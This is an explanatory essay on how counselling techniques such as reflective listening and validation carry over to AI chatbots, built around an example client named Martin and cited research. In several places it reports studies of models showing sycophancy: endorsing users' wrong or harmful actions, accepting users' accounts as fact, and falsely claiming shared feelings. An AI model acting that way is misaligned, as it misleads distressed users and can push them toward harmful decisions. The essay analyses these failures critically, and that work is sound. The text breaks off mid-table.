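# Counselling techniques in AI models: which ones transfer safely from the helping professions

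## What counsellors do in a conversation, and what keeps it safe

Counselling techniques are things a helper says or does in a conversation for a purpose, such as reflecting a person's words back to them or telling them that a feeling makes sense. Counsellors, psychotherapists, social workers and helpline volunteers learn these techniques in training. They use them with safeguards that a client may barely notice, such as an initial assessment, supervision and a complaints procedure. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now produce many of the same sentences for a very large number of people, mostly without those safeguards. A technique transfers safely to a model if it still helps people and its known harms stay under control, either without the human safeguards or with a working substitute for them.

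Suppose a client named Martin tells his counsellor that he only drinks because the flat has been so quiet since his wife left. The counsellor could respond with any of a dozen techniques.

| Technique | What the helper does | What Martin might hear |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Asks something that yes or no cannot answer | "What are the evenings like?" |
| Reflection | Gives back what the person said (simple) or what they seem to mean or feel (complex) | "You drink because you're lonely." |
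| Summary | Gathers several things the person has said into one statement | "So there's the quiet, the bad sleep, and the row with your boss." |
| Affirmation | Names a strength or an effort | "You got through Tuesday without a drink, and Tuesday was hard." |
| Validation | Tells the person that their feeling or reaction makes sense given their situation | "After twelve years of company, of course the quiet hurts." |
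| Motivational interviewing (MI) | Draws out the person's own reasons for a particular change | "What would be better if you drank less?" |
| Challenge | Points to a gap or contradiction in the person's account | "You say nobody would notice, but your sister rings every night." |
| Teaching | Explains a problem or a way of managing it | "Alcohol gets you to sleep, then wakes you at four." |
| Planning | Works out specific next steps with the person | "Where will you be at six on Friday?" |
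| Risk assessment | Asks about danger to the person or to others | "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" |
| Reassurance | Tells the person that what they fear is unlikely or will pass | "The first months are usually the worst." |
| Handoff | Passes the person to a human or service able to take responsibility for them | "Shall we ring your GP together now?" |

Unlike the other techniques in the table, MI is a whole style of counselling. It uses several of the smaller techniques, and the table gives only a typical question from it. Validation should stop short of endorsement, which means agreeing that a person's belief, judgement or plan is correct. A counsellor can tell Martin that his anger at his wife makes sense without agreeing that she set out to ruin him.

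### Where the techniques came from

Much of the list goes back to Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who developed client-centred therapy in the 1940s. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) told counsellors to show their understanding through "sensitive reflection and clarification of the client's attitudes", and described an acceptance that involves "neither approval nor disapproval". He also told them to avoid questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and reassurance, though roughly half the entries in the table break those rules.

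Later schools brought back some of the forbidden techniques. Motivational interviewing (MI) keeps Rogers's empathy but guides the conversation towards a specific change that the client has chosen, according to *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a manual from SAMHSA, the US government's agency for substance use and mental health. Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for people at high risk of suicide, made validation a formal part of treatment and paired it with problem solving. Barrett's outline in *DBT* (2020) lists these two as the core strategies.

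Allen Ivey (1968) divided listening into three separate skills and used video to train beginning counsellors in them in a short time. The skills were attending to the client, reflecting feeling and summarising feeling. Other programmes of the period taught similar "microskills" to teachers, parents and lay helpers. Samaritans, a helpline that Chad Varah founded in London in 1953, had volunteers talk by telephone to strangers in despair, many of whom never gave a name or rang again. Helplines are the nearest human precedent for a chatbot, although a helpline volunteer has had training and has colleagues to talk to after a bad call.

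If listening can be broken down into skills that a novice can learn from video, as Ivey held, software can plausibly learn them too. Rogers, however, doubted that the technique worked alone. He quoted a young minister who had learned it and found "a certain woodenness of response" that persisted despite practice, until he realised that the technique demanded warmth. SAMHSA similarly calls MI techniques ineffective without a collaborative relationship. The minister's story is an anecdote and SAMHSA's manual is about human counsellors, so neither establishes whether a well-made reflection from a program helps anybody.

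### One client, from intake to complaint

Five safeguards help keep the conversation safe in ordinary care: assessment, informed consent, continuity, supervision and accountability. If Martin's counsellor belongs to the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), they work under its *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026), which has applied to members since the start of November 2026. The closest American document is the American Counseling Association's *2014 ACA Code of Ethics* (2014); the association promised the final text of a new *ACA Code of Ethics* (2026) for autumn 2026. Counsellors do not always follow these codes, but the codes show which safeguards the profession thinks a conversation needs.

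At the first meeting the counsellor asks how much Martin drinks, how he sleeps, what medication he takes, whether he has thought of suicide and who else is treating him. This assessment decides whether counselling is the right service. A person who drinks heavily every day can have seizures if they stop suddenly, so Martin may need a doctor before he needs counselling. Under the American Counseling Association's code, counsellors must not take on clients they lack the competence to help. They must suggest somebody better placed, and stop even if the client refuses the referral. Counsellors also use the assessment to judge whether a technique is safe. Practitioners of motivational interviewing (MI) listen for change talk, which is anything a person says in favour of changing, and encourage more of it. Encouraging Martin's resolve to quit tomorrow is good practice if he drinks lightly, but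 dangerous if he is physically dependent on alcohol.

The counsellor and client then settle the terms of the work. American counsellors must explain the purposes, techniques, limits and risks of the service, as well as their own qualifications, both in writing and aloud, and must treat consent as ongoing. BACP members give the client a record of the working agreement and explain the limits of confidentiality, so Martin knows who might hear about a suicidal thought before he mentions one. He and the counsellor also agree on a goal, such as not drinking on weeknights, and review it as they go, because without one it is hard to tell whether the conversations are helping him or are just pleasant.

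Then they meet every week, and this continuity lets the counsellor find out when a technique has gone wrong. In the third session she guesses that Martin is lonely, and he says no, he is ashamed. In the sixth she notices that he has stopped mentioning his sister. She keeps notes, which the American code requires partly for continuity, so the work can continue after a holiday or a change of counsellor. Over the same weeks they build, or fail to build, a working alliance, meaning the bond between them and their agreement on goals and tasks.

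Martin's counsellor talks through her cases with a supervisor, an experienced practitioner whom he never meets. If she has grown fond of him and slid into agreeing that everything is his wife's fault, she is badly placed to notice it herself. BACP wants supervision to be independent of line management, so that the person who hears her doubts is not her manager. It also wants agreement on who holds key responsibilities for clients. Counselling Tutor, a training company, reports that applicants for BACP accreditation can count only client hours backed by an hour and a half of supervision a month. In DBT, a consultation team for the therapists is one of the treatment's four components, alongside individual therapy, a skills group and telephone coaching.

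In the eighth week Martin says he has been saving up tablets. The counsellor asks him directly about suicide and arranges a handoff. If the danger is immediate and serious, she shares information within the law and her own policies, as she warned him at the start she might. The handoff relies on several safeguards. She has a baseline to compare him with, he already knows the rules, and she has a duty to act. If the work later goes well, she gives him notice before it ends. BACP members must appoint an executor who can contact clients if the counsellor dies.

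If the counselling goes badly, the counsellor must promptly explain what happened and its likely effects, and apologise. She carries indemnity insurance. Martin can complain, and a professional conduct panel will judge her against the framework; she could lose her registration. But UK law does not reserve the title "counsellor", so someone BACP expels can keep practising, whereas American states license counsellors and can revoke their licences. AAMFT, the American family therapists' association, enforces its code through an ethics committee. Breaching the American Counseling Association's code does not by itself establish legal liability, which the courts decide.

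### The same remark, typed to a chatbot

Now suppose Martin types his remark into a general assistant at one in the morning. The model has little beyond his text, any history he volunteers and, in some products, notes stored from earlier chats. It cannot hear his voice or smell drink on him. Nobody rings if he doesn't come back. He has accepted terms of service, but he hasn't agreed on a goal with anyone or been told about the risks. No licensing board can discipline the model, though the company behind it may answer to courts and regulators. Under the BACP framework, a member who uses an AI tool must assess its risks, obtain the client's informed consent before entering personal data, and remain responsible for every decision. No professional owes Martin any of this when he opens the app on his own.

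The model's manner comes from four sources:

- **Pretraining** adjusts the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which includes self-help books, advice forums and fictional therapists. A model can already produce a passable reflection after this stage.
- **Preference training** adjusts it towards replies that human or AI raters prefer. Raters tend to like agreement, so this stage can feed sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or side with the user beyond what the facts support.
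- **Written behaviour guidelines** set out how the company wants the model to act, and developers use them to write or grade training examples.
- **The system prompt** is a block of instructions that whoever runs the product places ahead of the conversation. A start-up can turn a general model into a "wellness coach" with one paragraph and no retraining.

Raters usually judge a reply right away, so they don't learn how the person was doing a month later. A counsellor can learn this through weekly sessions.

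The makers of a purpose-built therapy product, such as Wysa or Woebot, choose a problem and a population. They can screen users with a questionnaire before the first exchange, restrict what the program may say, and run a trial on the product that people will actually use. A general assistant is open to everyone and has to respond to a user in crisis as well as one who wants help with a tax return. Labels don't reliably distinguish the two kinds of product. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) points out that some chatbots may already deliver what amounts to therapy while denying it to avoid regulators, and that others may claim to offer therapy without an evidence base. A good trial of one specialised product is therefore weak evidence about a general assistant that uses similar words.

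### How many people use models this way

Most of this use seems to involve general assistants. In a British poll of people who had used chatbots for their mental health, 66% had used general-purpose ones and 29% had used specialised platforms, according to Healthcare Management's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. The most common reason for using chatbots was ease of access (41%), and 24% mentioned long waits for care.

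Total numbers are harder to establish. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. In that survey, 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, against 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those 65 and over. The figure for all adults was 10% (The Next Web, 2026). KFF, a health research organisation, got 16% in a survey that began the day after Pew's closed, but its category, use for mental health or emotional wellbeing, was looser.

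RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that about 8.2 million people in this age group use chatbots for mental health advice. That is nearly one in five, up from 13.1% a year earlier and close to the 19.8% who had counselling from a professional.

Larger figures are usually percentages of AI users, not of the whole population. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported in November on a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turned to it for help with mental health, as did almost half of those in severe distress. Bodner and colleagues pooled the available surveys and estimated the share at about 27% of AI users, though published estimates range from 3% to 70%. The lowest comes from Anthropic, which counted conversations rather than people and found that 2.9% of 4.5 million chats with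 Claude were emotional in nature. Somebody who confides in a chatbot once a month and uses it for work every day barely affects that percentage. Survey quality matters for the higher estimates. Polls that verified their respondents' identity averaged 19%, while online polls with no stated check averaged 35.8%. Pew's 10% of all adults works out at about a fifth of chatbot users, which is close to the verified polls and probably the safer figure to use.

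Users give mixed reports on whether the help is any good. In the British poll, 66% found the chatbots beneficial. Bodner and colleagues record that 11% of users in a UK survey said a chatbot had given them harmful information about suicide, and another 11% reported new or worse symptoms of psychosis. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show whether the chatbots caused the benefits or the harms. Young adults use chatbots for support more than any other age group, but in Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), 49% of those under 30 thought chatbots do more to hurt than help lonely people who use them, while 23% thought they do more to help.

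### Four questions for each technique

Some techniques may need very little around them and others a great deal, so a verdict on "AI therapy" as a whole would be too coarse to be useful. Four questions separate them:

1. What produces the technique's benefit?
2. Which safeguard contains its harm when a human uses it?
3. Does a deployed model have that safeguard?
4. If it doesn't, can anything replace it?

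The line about alcohol and sleep helps mostly because it is true and clear, and a model can make it both. It can do harm if given to the wrong person, such as a dependent drinker who hears it as a reason to stop drinking tonight. In human care, assessment guards against this. A general assistant has not assessed Martin, but it could ask how much he drinks before it explains anything. That might be an adequate substitute if the assistant asks reliably and changes what it says next when the answer is worrying.

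## Reflective listening

Reflective listening should be one of the easier techniques for a model to copy, because a reflection is only a sentence or two based on what the person has just said. The helper guesses what the person means, states the guess, and finds out whether it was right. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange in which the client talks about something distressing, the therapist offers an understanding of it, and the client confirms or rejects that understanding.

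### One sentence, reflected three ways

Martin, the client from the previous section, says, "I only drink because the flat has been so quiet since my wife left." His counsellor could reflect this in several ways, and each could be wrong for a different reason.

| Reflection | What the counsellor might say | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "Since she left it's been quiet, and the quiet is what gets you drinking." | He drinks at lunch with colleagues too. |
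| Complex | "The drink keeps you company." | He isn't lonely. He is ashamed. |
| Summary | "So she's gone, the evenings are silent, you're sleeping badly, and a drink gets you to bedtime." | He slept badly for years before she left. |

The simple reflection is fairly safe but gives him little new information. The complex one is riskier because the counsellor may guess wrong. If he answers, "No, it's not company, it stops me thinking about what I did," she learns something important from her mistake. But if he let the guess pass, she would spend the next half hour on loneliness.

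Much of Elliott and colleagues' advice to therapists is about protecting this correction. The further a reflection goes beyond what the client said, the more tentatively the therapist should put it. If the client hesitates or agrees only halfheartedly, the therapist should take it as a sign of having missed the point, and say so. Therapists should guess only at things the client could plausibly be aware of, since Martin cannot correct a claim about something he cannot notice in himself.

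When a counsellor reflects a client's meaning inaccurately, the most immediate safeguard is that the client can correct it. Most other techniques depend more on things outside the conversation, such as an intake assessment or a supervisor. Reflective listening should therefore transfer more safely to a model, provided that people correct a chatbot as readily as they correct a counsellor.

### What goes missing in text

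Elliott and colleagues describe a reflection that failed. A client they call Paula was talking about feeling like a failure, and her therapist made an ambitious guess about how she was criticising herself. Paula said nothing for a while, sighed heavily, stayed silent for another 8.8 seconds and then said "no". A therapist trained to listen for such signs would probably have recognised the sigh as disagreement.

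In a typed conversation, the "no" would be the first sign of trouble, and a less forthright client might instead type "yeah I suppose" and move on. A model that receives only the text cannot tell whether that reply took two seconds or two minutes.

Text also lacks the vocal and facial cues that can make a reflection tentative. A counsellor can say "you're lonely" with a slight rise in her voice and a raised eyebrow, and Martin will hear a question. On a screen, the same words read like a verdict, so the model has to put the tentativeness into the wording: "I may have this wrong, but it sounds as if the evenings are lonely. Is that it, or is it something else?" A model can do this easily, and it can treat "I guess" as a probable no. These are reasonable substitutes for tone and pauses, but they still depend on users being willing to contradict a machine that writes fluently.

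### Whether reflections help clients

How often a therapist uses reflections barely predicts whether the counselling works. Elliott and colleagues pooled 43 samples covering 2,710 clients and tested whether the frequency of reflections correlated with what clients said next, how sessions went and how clients were doing after treatment. The average correlation was about .02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Complex reflections did no better than simple ones, possibly because a more speculative reflection is more likely to be wrong. Summaries (.15) and reflections of change talk (.12) had slightly higher correlations, but both results could easily be due to chance.

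Reflections may still be useful despite this result. The underlying studies counted reflections without judging their quality. Where a study reported only that an effect was not significant, the reviewers entered it as zero, which pulls the average towards zero. Therapists may also reflect more with clients who are struggling, which would hide a benefit.

A therapist's empathy predicts outcome better than reflection does. Across 82 samples and 6,138 clients, empathy had a correlation of .28 with outcome, accounting for roughly 8% of the variation (Elliott and Bohart, 2018). Ratings of how empathic the therapist seemed predicted outcome better than measures of how accurately the therapist read the client. This weakens the view that the correction step is all that matters, and is mildly encouraging for the use of chatbots, which are good at seeming to understand. But clients may also rate their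 therapists more favourably because they are getting better.

In a larger study, *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues used software to code counselling skills in 2,974 sessions by 48 therapists at a university counselling centre. Clients of therapists who reflected more than their colleagues ended treatment slightly less distressed. Within one therapist's caseload, however, clients who received more reflections did no better than those who received fewer. If additional reflections themselves helped clients, the second comparison should have shown an effect too. More likely, either frequent reflection is a habit of therapists who are good for other reasons, or good therapists reflect more with the clients who need it. The software's empathy score did not predict outcome, but it varied so little between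 sessions that the study was unlikely to detect a relationship.

Research on crisis helplines, the nearest human precedent for a chatbot, is mixed on active listening, the family of techniques that includes reflection. In 2007 Mishara and colleagues reported on 2,611 calls they had monitored at 14 helplines. In the 1,431 crisis calls they analysed, empathy, respect and collaborative problem solving were related to good outcomes, but active listening was not. An earlier study by Mishara and Daigle had given some support to active listening.

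In *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises* (2021), Cox, Wojcik and colleagues suspected that the order of the techniques might explain the conflict. They studied 269 typed chats between suicidal adults and counsellors at a Canadian crisis centre. Coders classified what counsellors did in each turn as active listening, such as restating or reflecting feelings, or as problem solving, such as giving information or direct guidance. They judged that the crisis had resolved in 202 chats, for instance because the person was clearly less suicidal or distressed, and had not resolved in the other 67.

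Listening made up a similar share of resolved chats (63%) and unresolved ones (67%), but the share changed differently as the chats went on. Both kinds began with well over 80% listening. In the resolved chats, counsellors then shifted towards problem solving, more slowly in the middle, until listening made up less than a tenth of what they did. In the unresolved chats, the shift was slower, and counsellors moved back towards listening late in the chat.

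The reversal is probably the weakest finding in the study because it appears at around the sixtieth turn, whereas the average chat had 31, so it rests on a small number of very long conversations. The difference in pace is better supported, but it doesn't show that moving on causes recovery, because a counsellor whose client stays in despair has little choice but to go back to listening. Cox and colleagues suggest that some counsellors had moved on too early and were trying to repair the relationship. The study supports listening first and then working on the problem, but not a rule that a model should start giving advice at turn fifteen.

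### What models do with the technique

Models reflect what people say almost every time someone confides in them. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had six models answer people seeking support on Reddit, and found paraphrases in 95% to 100% of the replies. In their first study, the human writers, who had a background in psychology, paraphrased nearly as often (91%), but the models' replies were more uniform. Between 83% and 90% of the models' replies in that study opened by paraphrasing and validating, went on to advice and information, and then alternated between comfort and more advice, compared with 40% of the human replies.

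In that study, between 1% and 11% of the models' replies contained a question about the person. The models stated a guess and acted on it without waiting for the person to say whether it was right. The user can object in the next message, but by then the model has already given five pieces of advice based on the guess. The researchers tested models that are now at least a generation old, and collected only single replies to forum posts, so a current assistant in a live chat may well do better.

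The same opening appears in real conversations. *Generative Confidants* (2026) collected diaries and chat transcripts from people who use AI for emotional support. It reports that the model usually first responded to a difficulty by reflecting the feeling back, with phrases such as "It sounds like you're going through". This is probably part of why some participants felt heard.

In *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for reflections that linked a smoker's latest answer to something the smoker had said earlier. Raters accepted 88% of them. Newer models should beat that figure, but an acceptable reflection doesn't necessarily help the smoker. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which some versions of a chatbot reflected each answer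 back and another just replied "thank you". A week later, smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen with every version, with no significant differences between versions. But the most developed reflecting version came across as more empathic than the "thank you" version, and only it significantly raised smokers' readiness to quit. It also asked extra questions, so these results can't be attributed to the reflections alone.

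Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, compared GPT-4o mini's replies with those of human therapists. They took transcripts of 154 motivational interviewing sessions from public videos, some of them demonstrations or role-plays. At each of 3,706 points where the therapist spoke, they gave the model the conversation so far and asked it for the next line. The model's wording was not much like the therapist's (average similarity 0.29, where 1 is identical), although an automated judge rated the replies fairly appropriate (0.72 out of 1). GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and no clinician rated its replies, so both scores are weak evidence of how well current models respond.

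Their analysis of the mismatches is more useful. Where the two differed most, the therapist was often clarifying, asking a direct follow-up question or closing the session, while the model was reflecting and keeping the conversation going. The model was also much wordier. MI coding manuals count reflections, so a model that reflects when a therapist would do something else can look more skilled than it is. The design also favoured the model, because at every turn it was continuing a conversation that a human had steered. If it had conducted forty turns itself, it would have had to respond to the effects of its own earlier reflections.

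### Feeling heard, and what the label does

Reflections are meant to make a person feel heard, and models do this well. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak compared replies from AI and from humans. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people in that study generally rated the AI replies as more supportive, but felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. When both kinds of reply were accurately labelled, the two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by AI and by humans.

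Later work has confirmed both findings. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a review of 19 comparisons, all of which favoured AI, by about half a standard deviation on average. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the label alone in nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote every reply, and only the stated source changed. People found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Merely suspecting that a human had used AI to write a reply lowered its rating.

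The comparison with professionals favours the models somewhat. In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) had 431 people read a scenario about verbal harassment and rate replies to it. For taking the target's point of view, GPT-4o averaged 4.95, mental health professionals 4.23 and laypeople 4.11. But the professionals were writing short answers to a bare scenario, with nobody to question or correct them. They couldn't do most of what they are trained to do, whereas the format limits a model very little. The raters were also only imagining the harassment.

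People tend to choose empathy from a human even though they rate AI empathy higher (*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*). *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) suggests one explanation, which is that a person who takes the trouble to understand us now is normally likely to be around later. When Martin's counsellor accurately reflects what he means, he also learns that someone who understands him will be there next Thursday, which he can't learn from a chatbot that says the same thing.

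It is also unclear how much people benefit from feeling heard by a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who talked to assigned chatbots over three weeks. Feeling understood by the chatbot was the only measure that rose over time, and it rose fastest with a sycophantic bot. Feeling understood by another person tends to go with benefits in how people see themselves and their relationships, but in this study the effect was largely limited to the chat.

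Telling people that they are talking to a machine does not make the content safer either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studies a chatbot instructed to treat the user's conduct as justified while staying polite and empathic. Warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them. Honest labelling is still right, but it does not replace the user checking a reflection and rejecting it if it is wrong.

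### Where reflection goes wrong

Suppose Martin types, "My sister has turned the whole family against me," and a model replies, "It must be awful that your sister has turned everyone against you." This is premise acceptance, which means replying as if a person's account of the facts were true, without questioning it. The reply sounds like an ordinary reflection, and Martin has no reason to correct it because it agrees with him. Martin is the authority on how he feels but not on what his sister told their mother, so a better reply is "You feel shut out, and you think your sister is behind it," which is just as warm but presents the claim as his view.

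The difference grows over a long chat because a model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier statements. After ten unattributed reflections, the sister's campaign has become an assumed fact in the conversation. If the belief is a delusion, the consequences can be much worse. This is probably the easiest failure of reflection to fix, since the fix is mostly to add a few words of attribution, which developers can test for.

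Added meaning is harder to catch. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a smoker complains of bad breath and later mentions wanting to cut down, and the reflection suggests that cutting down might help with the breath. The smoker never gave that as a reason, but the addition is harmless. It is riskier for a model to say "It sounds as if you never really felt safe in that marriage" to someone who is upset and inclined to agree. The suggestion is fluent, would explain a lot of their misery, and is easier to accept than to dispute. A counsellor who made it might notice a month later that it didn't fit with anything else the client said, whereas an assistant that keeps notes between chats could store it as a fact about the user.

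Ratings of feeling heard cannot detect this failure, because someone who has accepted the added meaning will feel very well understood. A cautious developer would have a general assistant use mostly simple reflections and summaries, and phrase any deeper guess as a question. Users would lose little, since complex reflections showed no advantage even when trained therapists used them.

Reflective listening can also keep a conversation from getting anywhere. Models seem able to err in both directions. The Reddit replies jumped to advice within a paragraph, while the model in the MI sessions kept reflecting when the therapist would have moved on. A counsellor has a time limit and a goal agreed with the client, which a chatbot lacks unless somebody builds them in. Once the person has confirmed a reflection or two, the model could summarise and ask what would help now, such as working on the problem,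 ringing someone, or being listened to a little longer. This follows the general direction of the resolved crisis chats and leaves the timing to the person, who can feel whether they are ready.

The last failure is claiming to share the feeling. "I totally get it" appears among the model openings in *Generative Confidants*. Rogers defined empathy as sensing the client's world as if it were one's own, "without ever losing the 'as if' quality", and a human counsellor who tells Martin she knows exactly how he feels has lost that quality. A model that makes the same claim also falsely implies that it has lived through something similar, such as coming home to an empty flat. The models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study never invented a personal experience, so outright fabrication may be rare, but the milder claims are common enough to irritate people. One participant in *User Perceptions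 of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", though others found the same chatbot kind.

Chatbots should lose very little by dropping these claims. Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) felt understood by chatbots even though they doubted that a chatbot could care or share their feelings. Rubin and colleagues found that the AI label hurt replies most when they stressed shared emotion and care, so "I feel your pain" is the weakest reply a chatbot can offer a user who knows it's a machine. "That sounds exhausting, especially the evenings" shows the same understanding, and Martin can still correct the chatbot if the mornings are worse.

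## Validating feelings without endorsing beliefs

Unlike reflection, validation judges a person's reaction, and people seldom object to a judgement in their favour. If a chatbot wrongly tells a user that his sister has treated him badly, he will probably thank it rather than correct it. Users' corrections do much to keep reflective listening safe, but they give far less protection against mistaken validation.

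### Linehan's six levels

Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) has unusually detailed rules for validating people. Linehan divided validation into six levels, which UNC's *DBT Overview* (2017) lists by name. Suppose Martin's sister used to ring him every night but has not rung for three weeks.

| Level | What the therapist does | What Martin might hear |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Being present | Pays attention and shows it | "Take your time. I'm listening." |
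| 2. Accurate reflection | Gives back what he said | "Three weeks, and not one call." |
| 3. Reading cues | Guesses at something he hasn't said | "Were you hoping she'd ring on your birthday?" |
| 4. History | Connects the reaction to his past or his biology | "Your wife went quiet before she left, so silence scares you." |
| 5. Normalising | Tells him that most people would react this way | "Anyone would be hurt by that." |
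| 6. Radical genuineness | Talks to him as an equal | "Ouch. What a rotten three weeks." |

Palo Alto University's *Validation in DBT* advises therapists to phrase the third-level guess as a question and be willing to be wrong, as with complex reflections. At the fourth level, it describes behaviour as understandable given the person's history, but "not necessarily acceptable or effective". A therapist can understand why Martin drinks in an empty flat and still want him to stop.

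A model can reflect and normalise from text alone. It can connect Martin's reaction to his history only if he has shared some of it, and it misses most of the cues that the third level depends on. Normalising is easy for a model to do but also easy to get wrong, because it becomes advice when the model normalises an action instead of a feeling. "Anyone would cut her off" sounds as reassuring as "Anyone would be hurt", but it endorses cutting her off.

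DBT therapists should validate only what is valid. This can include thoughts and behaviour as well as feelings, since UNC lists emotional, behavioural and cognitive validation separately. If a client rightly believes that alcohol is ruining his sleep, his therapist can agree. She should not agree that his sister hates him just because the thought is painful.

Palo Alto University also tells clinicians to look for something to validate and to balance validation with change strategies, validating more early in treatment. UNC's list of techniques includes playing devil's advocate. A DBT therapist might tell Martin that his anger makes sense, but will soon ask what he intends to do about it. A chatbot that copies only the validation leaves out the part of the treatment meant to help him change.

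### Whether comfort lasts

Some experimental evidence supports pairing validation with a push to change. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tested the popular idea that talking about an upsetting experience gets it out of your system. They showed 89 people a short film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each person then talked about it for five to ten minutes with someone close to them, usually a friend. The researchers had told this person how to respond.

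Some listeners were empathic and others stayed emotionally neutral. Within each group, some also offered a more hopeful way to see the film, for instance that the footage had helped close the cattle markets it showed. Two days later, the participants watched the film again.

| Measure | Empathic or neutral listener | With or without reframing |
|---|---|---|
| Upset straight after talking (1 to 10) | 7.01 with empathy, 6.23 without | 6.17 with reframing, 7.10 without |
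| Upset two days later | No significant difference | 5.70 with reframing, 7.08 without |
| Closeness to the listener (1 to 7) | 6.46 with empathy, 5.95 without | No significant difference |

Empathy left people feeling closer to the listener and less lonely, but also more upset. These effects were gone two days later, and only reframing led to a lasting recovery. People who had talked to an empathic listener still tended to rate the conversation as more beneficial, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

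Nils and Rimé also describe an earlier experiment by Lepore and colleagues, in which people discussed a film with a validating listener, discussed it with a challenging one, or did not talk about it. Only those with the challenging listener recovered better than those who did not talk. Other studies they review found that supportive listeners increased positive feelings, while listeners who worked on the problem reduced negative ones. This work supports the claim that validation makes people feel closer and better supported, but provides little evidence that validation alone lowers distress.

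The researchers told the reframing listeners to insist that the person's emotions were "completely normal and legitimate" before offering another view. The successful conversations therefore included some validation, so a model shouldn't skip it and go straight to reframing. Empathy and reframing also didn't interfere with each other, which suggests that a listener can offer both. But this was a small study of reactions to a film, and Martin may be much less willing to hear a hopeful view of his own sister than of a cattle market.

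According to the researchers, an emotion keeps returning while the interpretation behind it stays the same. Each time Martin says that his sister has turned against him, he repeats the same interpretation and feels the same hurt. Comfort eases the hurt for a few hours, then he needs to talk again. A friend might eventually tire of this and suggest another explanation, but a chatbot can provide the same comfort every night, and repeated reassurance causes other problems.

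### A feeling, an interpretation and a plan

At one in the morning Martin types: "My sister used to ring every night and she hasn't rung for three weeks. She's taken my wife's side and she wants me out of the family. I'm texting her now to say we're finished." He is hurt, he has an interpretation of her silence, and he plans to cut her off. A reply can validate or endorse each of these.

| Part of the message | A reply that validates | A reply that endorses |
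|---|---|---|
| Feeling: he is hurt and angry | "Three weeks of silence after a call every night would hurt anybody." | "You have every right to be furious after what she's done to you." |
| Interpretation: she has taken sides | "After losing your wife, I can see why silence looks like someone choosing her." | "It sounds as if she's made her choice, and it wasn't you." |
| Plan: end contact tonight | "I can see why you'd rather end it than keep waiting for the phone." | "Cutting off people who hurt you is healthy. You deserve better." |

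The endorsing reply to the feeling contains an accusation that is easy to miss. As far as anyone knows, Martin's sister has only stopped ringing, but "After what she's done to you" treats her silence as an offence. The validating reply to the interpretation explains how Martin could have come to believe it, while the endorsing one confirms it without first-hand knowledge of what happened. "You deserve better" may be the riskiest phrase in the table, because it sounds kind to Martin but implies that his sister has treated him badly.

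A model can also endorse the plan without commenting on it. If Martin asks for help with the wording and the model drafts a firm, dignified text, it has helped him end the relationship.

A better reply would validate the hurt, be honest about what the model doesn't know, and slow the plan down:

> "Going from a call every night to three weeks of silence would hurt anybody, and I can see why it looks as if she's picked a side. I've only heard your half of this, though, and I don't know why she stopped. Did anything happen the last time you spoke? You can still send the text tomorrow."

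Sometimes the interpretation deserves validation too. If Martin had written that his sister hit him, or emptied his bank account, the model could say that this was abuse or theft without hearing from her. A workable test is whether he is describing something he saw her do or guessing at her motives. He can report that the phone didn't ring, but he can't observe that she wants him out of the family. (A delusional belief needs more care than this test provides.)

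Martin's counsellor also hears only his side, but she remembers that he stopped mentioning his sister some weeks ago, and she can ask next week what happened. If he then admits that he rang his sister drunk, shouted at her, and has not apologised, the counsellor can revise her view and try to correct her mistake if she sympathised too quickly. A general assistant answers once, Martin sends the text ten minutes later, and the assistant may never learn how it turned out. A mistake could do serious harm, because his sister may be the only person who would notice if he stopped answering the phone.

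### When the model takes the user's side

Models have often endorsed what users do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models approved of a user's actions. They call this social sycophancy because the model affirms the person, not just a factual claim.

| What the models read | Number of items | How often the models endorsed the action |
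|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% above human advisers, who endorsed 39% |
| Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | 6,560 | 47% |

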